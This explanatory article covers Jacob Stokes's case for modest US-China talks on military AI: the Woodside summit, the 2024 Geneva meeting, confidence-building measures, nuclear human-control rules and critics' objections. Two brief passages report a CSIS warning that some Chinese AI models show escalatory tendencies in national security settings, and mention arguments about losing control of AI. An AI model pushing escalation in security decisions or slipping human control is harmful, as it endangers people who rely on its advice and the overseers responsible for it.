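# Jacob Stokes on the US-China AI talks after the Woodside summit

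## The Woodside agreement and the Geneva meeting

Jacob Stokes is a senior fellow at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he is also deputy director of the programme on Indo-Pacific security. He works on US-China relations and Chinese military policy. According to his CNAS staff profile, *Jacob Stokes*, he previously served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president, and worked in Congress for Senator Amy Klobuchar and for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Since 2023, usually with co-authors, he has argued that the United States and China should hold modest, practical talks on the risks of military AI (AI for any military purpose, from logistics and intelligence to weapons and command) while they continue to compete.

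In November 2023, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials from both sides held a day of talks in May 2024.

### Woodside, November 2023

The two presidents met on 15 November at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, near San Francisco. Besides the AI talks, they agreed to reopen military contacts that China had suspended the year before, to set up a working group against the fentanyl trade, and to increase passenger flights.

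Each government then published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting, and the two differ on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), both leaders saw a need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), a sentence about strengthening dialogue and cooperation lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" alongside counternarcotics, without mentioning risk or safety. Biden told reporters that evening that the two sides would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

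The missing phrase is weak evidence on its own, because officials choose what goes into a readout, but other passages in the Chinese text support the same reading. Xi named AI together with climate change as an emerging area for "mutually beneficial cooperation". He also attacked US export controls, investment screening and sanctions as a way of containing China. Since October 2022, the export controls had restricted sales to China of the high-end chips that companies use to train AI systems. According to the White House, Biden told Xi that he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used to undermine US security. Chinese officials could reasonably read the agreement as an opening for cooperation and a chance to raise their objections to the chip controls, while American officials could as reasonably read it as an agreement to talk about dangerous systems.

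Before the talks began, the Brookings Institution's *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* noted the gap between the White House's wording and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. It traced the difficulty to the word "AI", which in such conversations had covered everything from self-driving cars and facial recognition to autonomous weapons and ChatGPT. It recommended picking a few specific problems and leaving the hopeless ones alone. Its two examples of hopeless ones were a Chinese attempt to use the channel to reopen the issue of chip controls and an American attempt to use it to condemn surveillance inside China, and something close to both happened in Geneva.

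### The months between

Military contacts revived quickly. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and lower-ranking officers met in person in January, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) recounted. The AI talks took longer to arrange. Officials held several conversations about the agenda, and in April 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met in Beijing and agreed to hold the first formal talks, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral.

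Setting an agenda did not align the two governments' priorities. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a note quoted by Han (2024) in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that US officials mainly wanted to manage the most powerful and risky models, while Beijing preferred to talk about developing AI cooperatively. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Han that even without such cooperation, China could gain insight and influence by attending and present itself as a responsible power. Zhao did not expect the meeting to go far into military uses. He thought that Chinese policy experts favoured limits on AI in nuclear weapon systems, but that the subject was politically unappealing to the leadership.

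On the Friday before the meeting, US officials briefed reporters and set expectations very low. The talks were "not going to be focused on any particular deliverables", one official said in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The official ruled out joint research and added that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which excluded the chip controls from the talks. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that the officials did not expect a joint statement either.

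Their reasons for going anyway were partly about safety and partly about competition. "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict," an official said in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). Stokes reasons similarly. Han reported that another official told reporters that serious engagement with China would make other countries readier to accept the American approach to AI. The officials were vague about nuclear weapons. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match a US declaration that only humans would decide on nuclear use, but when a reporter asked whether the delegation would prioritize this, an official promised only to discuss "the full range of risks", according to the Reuters account on TechCentral.

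### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The meeting lasted seven hours and took place at a Geneva hotel. The Japan Times reported roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese.

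The two governments published matching lists of the agencies present. The Americans came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry or a military command. That absence is probably the most revealing fact about the meeting for anyone who, like Stokes, wanted the two countries to begin with military AI. The leaders had restarted military talks and created AI talks at the same summit, and six months later the two were still separate.

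The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The Americans stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not specify the misuse. Before the meeting, though, a US official had complained that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that harmed American and allied security.

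The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, covers some of the same ground. Both sides presented their views of AI's risks and the steps they were taking at home, and recognised that AI brought opportunities as well as risks. The Chinese delegation then called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. It was protesting against policies that US officials had declared non-negotiable a few days earlier. Each side ended with a general pledge. The Americans promised to keep lines of communication open, and the Chinese said both sides would carry out what the presidents had agreed. Neither government announced a date for a second meeting.

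Neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons, but the subject may have come up. The Japan Times reported that officials on each side stressed a shared wish to avoid a computer-triggered nuclear war.

A week later, Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, took a fairly hopeful view in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). He observed that both countries had set low expectations, but argued that the meeting mattered as a precedent that later rounds could use to address human control of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration held no second round. Biden and Xi settled the question of human control of nuclear weapons themselves in Lima that November, but the two governments did not agree to launch a new AI dialogue until September 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say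 They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

### Why the delegations talked past each other

By 2026 several people who had attended or followed the talks were describing Geneva more harshly than the readouts had. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted. Four people who had been in the room gave a similar account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested in the same article that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability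 as a trap. He also thought that Xi and Wang had sincerely authorised the talks, but with much less urgency than the Americans felt.

Others blamed the choice of delegates or the preparation. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, complained that Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blamed both sides. He called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), because each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and the day's goals.

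The claim about agendas is easy to believe because the two Woodside readouts show it. The claim about expertise is weaker. China's science and industry ministries took part, as did its internet regulator, which writes the country's rules for generative AI, so Doshi's complaint can only be that diplomats were in charge. The list of agencies does not show how much any individual knew about AI. The named critics are also all American, and Sullivan and Doshi had worked for the administration whose talks had disappointed. No comparable Chinese account accompanies theirs.

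Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, later joined CNAS. In 2026 he and Stokes wrote in favour of trying again, this time on military AI.

### Confidence-building measures

Stokes mostly wanted the talks to produce confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as sharing information or agreeing on a procedure, that lower the risk of accident or misreading between rivals without limiting their arsenals. Stokes and Remler described the idea, though not by that name, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They wrote that the two powers could agree to measures "designed to prevent accidents and enhance general stability" that would not put unrealistic constraints on military innovation.

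The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is a good Cold War example. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been shadowing each other at close range for years, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and refrain from mock attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Neither side gave up any vessels under the agreement, and the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

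Arms control limits the weapons themselves. The day after the naval agreement, in the same city, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms accords, which capped missile launchers and anti-missile sites. These caps depend on counting, and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Nobody has an equivalent way to check the software inside a weapon. A rule of conduct requires much less proof, because each navy can see whether the other's ships keep their distance.

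Such measures help only against a war neither side wants, and only while both sides maintain them. China suspended military contacts in 2022, when tension over Taiwan was high, which shows how easily a government can close a channel just when it would be most useful. At Woodside, Biden argued for reopening the contacts by saying, "That's how accidents happen: misunderstandings."

Confidence-building measures also differ from unofficial expert talks, though the same ideas often appear in both. Diplomats call unofficial talks Track 2 and official negotiation Track 1. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a Track 2 session held in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva meeting. It brought together American and Chinese experts with close government ties, including the retired US general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's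 Joint AI Center. People in such meetings cannot commit their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a separate dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, said in the Brookings Institution podcast that this is useful because participants can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". One participant in the Thailand session claimed that AI would probably never have reached the Woodside agenda without earlier Track 2 work. Participants have an obvious interest in thinking so, but officials do need someone to prepare a subject this technical before it goes to their leaders.

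The Thailand group had covered military AI in more detail than the published record of the Geneva meeting does. In one exercise, an algorithm failure caused an invented country's weapon to hit another's aircraft and kill the pilot. The experts concluded that in a tense moment nobody would believe it was an accident unless the military responsible had already done serious work on safety standards and openness about its systems. They then drafted guidelines for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate an accident and keep the faulty system out of service until it had fixed the cause. The American members discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand, where they hoped to finish the text. The guidelines would become a confidence-building measure only if the two governments adopted them.

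## The measures Stokes thought the two rivals could agree on

Stokes did not expect much from Woodside. The next day, in Tomazin's *U.S. and China Work to Stabilise Relationship* (2023), he said the summit was at best the beginning of a "tenuous process of stabilisation", and that Beijing's conduct over the following weeks and months would show how much it had achieved. He was also sceptical of the promise to reopen military contacts, saying in Tandon's *U.S. Sees Wins in China Summit but Tumultuous Year Looms* (2023) that governments often agree to talk "and then the meetings never happen". Neither remark was specifically about AI, but he took the same view of the AI talks when he testified about them eleven weeks later.

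### Talks within a competitive strategy

On 1 February 2024 Stokes testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, his former employer, which advises Congress. In his written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, he called talks with Beijing on AI risks "worthwhile" and supported holding them. He said the key would be "keeping expectations modest for what those talks can achieve".

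Stokes listed talks with China fourth among his five recommendations. The first three were to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, build up America's own military AI, and work with other countries on rules for its use. The fifth was to do more intelligence work on what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, can do. He called the existing chip controls, investment restrictions and sanctions "smart actions" that Washington would have to keep updating. He also wanted the Pentagon, in some cases, to fund future systems ahead of mature ones.

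Beijing would have been hard to persuade, because Stokes's first recommendation was to continue the policy that the Chinese delegation would protest in Geneva three months later. His agenda therefore depended on China's willingness to discuss accidents with a government that was openly trying to slow China's military progress.

Stokes had set out the dangers in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), which he wrote with Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene. The three identified five pathways by which military AI could increase strategic risk, their term for a greater risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. The testimony, which he partly adapted from that report, fills in the detail:

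- Many separate improvements, a lot of them in dull areas such as maintenance, logistics and training, could add up to a Chinese military edge.
- AI could damage decision-making by leaving leaders less time, by giving them bad information, or by helping a rival run large influence campaigns.
- Uncrewed autonomous systems could malfunction or provoke the other side. They could also tempt leaders into risks that they would not take with a crew aboard.
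- AI could make surveillance much more powerful, including in areas where few norms exist.
- AI could strengthen command and communications networks and also the attacks on them, so that leaders in a crisis might feel they had to use their forces or lose them.

The authors expected most of the changes to be "incremental and narrow" at first, according to a CNAS (2023) press release. On the military-edge pathway, Chinese AI could shift the balance of power by working well, without any malfunction or misunderstanding. Exchanging information would not reverse that shift, so Stokes relied on the competitive half of his programme to address it. He intended the talks for the other pathways and named three early topics in a single sentence, without explaining how any would work. Other researchers have described the mechanics in more detail.

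### A risk hierarchy

A risk hierarchy is an agreed ranking of military uses of AI from least to most dangerous. American and Chinese officials might list uses such as predicting when engines will need repair, choosing targets, steering drone swarms and warning of nuclear attack, then try to agree on an order.

The exercise could help each government learn, before a crisis, which uses of AI alarm the other. For example, an American office might regard software that tracks mobile missile launchers as ordinary reconnaissance. Stokes told the commission that Chinese experts fear such capabilities could undermine China's nuclear deterrent. If an enemy can find a country's missiles, it may be able to destroy them in a first strike. A ranking could cover all five pathways because it sorts uses of AI without restricting any of them.

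Agreeing on how to rank the risks would be hard. Melanie Sisson, in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, argues that states must first settle on a method, and one common method multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose a false alarm from an AI warning system has one chance in 10,000 each year of starting a war that kills 10 million people, which gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. A drone accident with one chance in ten of killing 100 people has an expected toll of ten, so it ranks far lower. But an official who puts the chance of the war at one in 10 million gets an expected toll of one, and would rank the drone accident higher.

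Nobody has the data to settle such a dispute. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replies to Sisson and quotes her admission that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. Xiao puts more weight on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Ranking the risks by harm alone would put anything nuclear at the top and leave the two sides arguing about the rest.

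Ranking the categories would reveal little secret information. Officials can do it without admitting which systems their governments have, although a government that names its worst fear also hints at its weaknesses. Compliance is barely an issue, because a ranking contains no promise to break. Any evidence that the ranking mattered would be indirect, such as stricter rules for the uses near the top or later negotiations that began with them.

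### Information about testing

Stokes also proposed "exchanging select information" about test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks on whether a system works as intended before and during use. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a version of this in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Under their version, governments would publish details of their testing processes but keep the capabilities of particular systems secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It promotes the practice abroad but doesn't share the reviews.

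Horowitz and Scharre worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety. A military that expects its rival to field a system first may cut its own testing short, and the rival may do the same if it sees or suspects this. Machine learning makes inadequate testing more dangerous because a system can perform well in the laboratory and fail when conditions change, and because militaries have very little training data on rare events such as a nuclear attack. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, insecure or badly trained systems could give decision-makers false information and lead to unintended escalation. Better testing would therefore address two of the five pathways, decision-making and autonomous systems.

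The main drawback of the exchange is that a rival that learns to test its AI properly may field more effective AI, a possibility the CNAS paper acknowledges. That would increase the risk of AI giving a rival a military edge, which worried Stokes, Sullivan and Greene. How much this matters depends on the system. Americans are safer if Chinese early-warning software does not raise false alarms, but they gain nothing from more accurate Chinese targeting. Stokes's proposal relies on the word "select" to make this distinction, and he did not say where he would draw the line.

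Horowitz and Scharre concede that nobody could enforce or verify common testing standards. American officials could read a Chinese document about test procedures without learning whether any PLA unit followed them, but a false description would do limited damage as long as the United States had not relaxed its own testing in return. The exchange would also need people who run such tests, and the published lists for Geneva included neither defence ministry. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that the Pentagon and the PLA must hold the talks on reducing these risks, and notes that China had refused an earlier approach.

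### Human control of nuclear use

Stokes's last topic was how to put into practice, and not only declare, the rule that people must stay "in the loop for actions related to nuclear weapons". The phrase "actions related to" covers more than the launch itself. Software could be used when sensors detect something, analysts judge what it is, advisers present options, a leader decides or crews carry out the order.

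The simplest rule bars any machine from ordering a launch. It would exclude a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the national leadership, and it would stop a malfunction from leading directly to nuclear use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that existing proposals of this kind do not mention AI systems that advise the humans. In the worst form of the decision-making pathway, warning software reports incoming missiles and a president has a few minutes to respond. A person still makes the decision, but relies largely on the software's report. Practical rules might require analysts to confirm an AI warning with a separate sensor, or require the system to show the basis for its conclusion.

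A discussion at that level of detail would require governments to reveal information about their nuclear command arrangements, which are among their most closely guarded secrets. China had long resisted nuclear talks, partly because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones and it feared that transparency would bring limits. But when Beijing agreed to nuclear arms talks in November 2023, Stokes called it "a significant historical shift" in Kirby's *There's a Sliver of Good U.S.-China News* (2023), because China was partly recognising that it was joining the class of the two largest nuclear powers.

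Neither side could inspect the other's command software to see whether it was following the rule. Horowitz and Scharre think this matters less than it would for a missile treaty, because most states would sign only if the rule already matched their practice, so cheating would do the other side little harm. But they allow that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation badly enough to sign and then cheat. Stokes thought China was unlikely to be such a state. He expected its leaders to hesitate before giving AI a role in strategic decisions because they insist on tight political control, above all of nuclear weapons.

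If he was right, the principle was easy for Beijing to accept because it required little change. Stokes also warned that AI might eventually help a country track submarines and land-based mobile missiles, a separate nuclear danger that a rule about who gives the launch order would not address.

### The proposals of May 2026

Stokes returned to the subject in a 2026 CNAS article with Remler, after Biden and Xi had met in Lima and endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler asked President Trump to take up what the leaders had left open. They wanted working-level experts to "hammer out what implementation looks like in concrete terms", which was essentially the topic Stokes had put to the commission two years earlier.

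Stokes and Remler also proposed extending the talks to conventional weapons. By then, militaries had used AI to plan and target strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East, and American forces had used it in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. Stokes and Remler thought exchanging views could help each side tell an accident from an intended use of an AI-enabled weapon. The two sides might then develop norms and standards, starting from American principles that 54 other countries supported, and work out the details in the revived military-to-military talks. Stokes and Remler did not return to the risk hierarchy or to testing, and the emphasis had shifted from how militaries build these systems to how the systems interact.

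### A collision at sea

Stokes and Remler illustrated the need by asking what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. They offered no procedure for either case, but other CNAS work contains most of the parts of a procedure for the collision.

Their example involves two drone ships, but according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft are at least as likely and potentially more serious. For example, an American drone ship could veer into a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at night and injure several sailors.

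With no agreed procedure, the frigate's captain cannot tell whether the software failed, a distant operator steered the vessel into him, or someone programmed it to behave that way. Nobody is aboard to answer the radio. Beijing probably believes the collision happened in Chinese waters, while Washington believes its vessel was exercising freedom of navigation. An American officer tries to telephone, but China has tended to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, so the call may go unanswered. Commanders on both sides know that the navy that strikes first in a missile war at sea has a large advantage.

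In a 2001 precedent that did not involve AI, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot was killed, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Isaac Kardon, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), thought positions had since hardened so much that another such incident would be "nearly impossible to deescalate".

Under an agreement, the drone ship would carry agreed markings and broadcast its position, and the frigate would have a radio frequency for reaching the drone ship's operators. When the steering failed, the drone ship would transmit a standard signal that it was out of control, as a War on the Rocks (2024) article recommends. The frigate's captain might then have time to turn away. If the ships still collided, the two militaries would use a hotline set up for such incidents, and the Americans would say what they knew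 and later share the results of an investigation.

Beijing could check the explanation against the frigate's own records, which would show the vessel's track and whether the distress signal came before the impact. The records could not prove that the failure was genuine, since a navy that wanted to ram a ship could send the signal first. That navy might pass off one collision as an accident, but not a series of them.

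The two countries could build on their maritime safety forum, which dates from 1998, and their 2014 rules for air and sea encounters, but the CNAS report found that uncrewed surface ships would need new agreements or amendments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 forum as a model for a standing channel on AI incidents, with regular meetings and a narrow scope.

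### Accidents and intentions

Stokes takes both civilian and military accidents seriously. In Kine's *Putin and Xi plot sanction resistance* (2024), he warned that a civilian system might accidentally shut down electricity grids or put satellites on a collision course. But he had already seen a limit to what talks with China could achieve. In Tandon's report on Woodside, he said military channels were the right place to deal with accidents and miscalculations, but that the bigger trouble was "dangerous and coercive" conduct by the PLA that looked deliberate. He was speaking of military contacts in general, but his point applies equally to AI measures that work through them.

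The record of earlier agreements supports him. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ships despite the encounter rules. In March 2023 a Russian aircraft harassed and collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the CNAS report concludes that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the incident. India and China had several border agreements when their troops began a series of deadly clashes in 2020. The agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

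Deliberate pressure and accidents are harder to separate at sea than they are in Stokes's sentence. A captain who cuts across another ship's bow means to frighten its crew but usually does not mean to collide. Each such manoeuvre creates another chance of a collision that neither government wants, and more autonomous vessels would mean more machines that may misjudge the distance. An agreed procedure can help after such a mistake, but it gives a commander no reason to stop the manoeuvres if his orders are to drive American ships away. That is why Stokes left that problem to deterrence and military strength.

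## Why he would start with military AI, and who disagrees

A collision between two drone ships is only one of many AI dangers that Washington and Beijing could discuss, so Stokes needed a reason to put military AI ahead of the rest. He and Remler gave one in their CNAS article, which appeared ten days before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. As a set of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Both governments want strategic stability, and both want to avoid escalation that neither intends.
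2. They have less in common on the other main AI subjects. Distrust over COVID-19 and over China's use of AI against dissidents gets in the way of talks on misuse. American and Chinese companies are fighting for the same markets. Ideas about how to handle social disruption differ as much as the two political systems do.
3. Talks are likeliest to succeed where the two governments' interests are closest.

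Stokes and Remler therefore call military AI "the most tractable issue in what could be a sprawling issue set". They assume, without saying so, that a shared interest in a subject makes it easier to discuss. That is open to doubt, because two governments can share an interest in a subject and still find it very hard to discuss when the details are secret. The Brookings Institution roadmap written after Woodside also listed military AI first, but called it arguably the most difficult challenge for the two governments to talk about.

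The claim that both sides worry about escalation has better support. Before the Beijing summit, Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese analysts expected the leaders to concentrate on broad issues, such as military AI risk channels that could keep a crisis from escalating. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* put escalation first, warning that Chinese AI models, particularly DeepSeek's, show escalatory tendencies in national security settings. It recommended that the leaders discuss common benchmarks.

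Stokes and Remler add that Washington gains even if the talks fail, because other countries would suffer in a war between the superpowers and would welcome an honest attempt to prevent one. If China walks out or grandstands, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant." They give no example, and other countries might not see it that way. In Geneva the Chinese delegation protested chip controls that American officials had refused to discuss. A Brazilian or Indonesian diplomat might call that either grandstanding or a fair complaint.

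### Other places to begin

Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, recommended a different starting point in The Diplomat's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published less than three weeks before the Geneva meeting. According to CNAS, his research covers military uses of AI, including its integration into nuclear weapon systems. But he wanted the two governments to begin by sharing standards and procedures for testing AI, mostly in civilian products. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which gave them a shared basis for this work. Testing standards would also affect far more civilians than soldiers, because military AI systems were still rare.

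Depp also argued that leaving security out would "create opportunities for a more candid negotiation". Explaining how a chatbot failed a test may embarrass a company, but explaining how a targeting system failed tells a possible enemy how to defeat it. Depp's list was much like Stokes's, but in a different order. He expected regular, reliable contact to be the hardest thing to achieve. He also wanted the two countries to find a way of sharing information about safety incidents that each would believe. He then moved on to procedures for naval drones that stop communicating and to human control of nuclear launches, a topic he considered "more fraught".

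By 2026 the case for starting outside the military was stronger, because civilian models had become more dangerous. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and declined to release it publicly. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, and pointed out that people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. He wanted the governments to start by discussing how to test for extreme risks, such as how best to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. He thought this conversation had been impossible in 2024 because only the Americans took such risks seriously. Since then the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark had said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

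In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) listed three technical dangers: AI that helps people attack computer systems, AI that helps them make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI whose mistakes could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They proposed that experts from both governments regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing these risks. The experts would not negotiate, so neither country's adoption of a safeguard would depend on the other's.

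This agenda is attractive because the feared attacker is often a third party. A terrorist with an engineered virus threatens both Beijing and Washington, and neither gains if the other is badly defended. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggested that the two countries might reach an early consensus on screening synthetic DNA. With military AI, by contrast, each government sees the other as the threat.

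Stokes and Remler were probably too pessimistic about misuse. After the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that new talks would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a dialogue but gave no such detail. Bessent's remark is therefore better evidence that Washington wanted to discuss misuse, despite distrust over COVID-19, than that Beijing had agreed to do so.

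Others proposed more. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described a trip to China on which they argued that both countries should worry about losing control of AI altogether. In autumn 2026, the Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, along with an agreed definition of the threats that would justify slowing down frontier AI.

### Doubts about talking at all

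Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, doubted that any choice of subject would help much. Just after Woodside, he wrote in its *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that "turning on and off working groups won't lead to meaningful breakthroughs". He welcomed anything that made a collision between fighter jets less likely, but doubted that hotlines would change dangerous PLA behaviour.

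Schneider relied on an interview with Michèle Flournoy, who had met her PLA counterpart twice a year as a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama. She told him that the Americans kept proposing a hotline and an incidents-at-sea agreement, and that the Chinese gave two reasons for refusing. They said that if Washington wanted these things so badly, it should offer something in return, such as no longer bothering China about Taiwan. They also said safety procedures would encourage the Americans to take more risks.

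Flournoy also said that the Chinese had "never been willing" to discuss such measures, which is too sweeping. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two countries signed two memoranda on military confidence-building measures in November 2014, and by the following September they had added annexes on air safety and crisis communications. Her account of what happens in a crisis has stronger support. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called the hotline for days before anyone answered.

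Other critics think that the process itself encourages accommodation, because officials will soften their policies to keep Beijing in the talks. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomacy can deliver firm messages, and that American officials may deter particular behaviour by explaining in advance how the United States would respond to it. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks also let Americans see where China is going with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities.

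This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that merely talking is a concession, although Chinese officials can learn about American AI at the meetings. It is a weaker answer to Flournoy's experience that Beijing wanted something in return for both the meetings and the measures. The best protection against such demands is a willingness to go without either. Stokes's low expectations help, since a government that expects little from talks has little reason to give anything up for them.

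### Agreements that only one side keeps

Stokes and Remler also anticipate the objection that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, supports this worry with two historical cases. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleship tonnage, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around limits it no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. R Street expects AI to be at least as difficult, because there is no equivalent of naval tonnage to count and a research programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them. Stokes had similarly told the US-China commission that China's military software is harder to observe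 by satellite than weapons are.

Neither case is much like Stokes's proposal. Both treaties restricted weapons, and Japan left the naval system openly, so better verification would not have helped. R Street also favours talks. It recommends crisis channels and a gradual consensus about AI-enabled military systems, which is close to Stokes's programme. Its main fear is that talks will drift into binding limits. That fear has some basis, since MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

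The cyber agreement of 2015 is a closer test, and Stokes and Remler themselves call China's record on it "cause for vigilance". In 2013 the security company Mandiant described break-ins at 141 firms by a group it linked to the PLA. The following year the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's state visit that September the press reported that the US might impose them. Beijing then sent a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks, according to Morrison (2019) in *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*.

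Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious hacking, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline. The agreement left each side free to spy for national security. Segal and Laskai note in *A New Old Threat* that this left room for attacks on defence contractors and on companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses.

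For a while the agreement seemed to work. The security company FireEye counted 60 network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the number seems to have started falling before the agreement, and Segal and Laskai offer two possible explanations for Beijing's behavior. It may have been moving the work from easily detected PLA hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, in which case it always meant to keep stealing without getting caught. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were tolerable, then lost interest as the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

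By November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he also said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Another intelligence official had said in August that Chinese activity was still well below its level before the agreement. The same year, the cyber policy expert James Lewis told Inside Cybersecurity that most people thought the deal was holding. Morrison found the agreement's effect hard to assess because the government had published no statistics on such intrusions. The dialogue took place four times up to October 2017 and then seems to have lapsed during the trade dispute.

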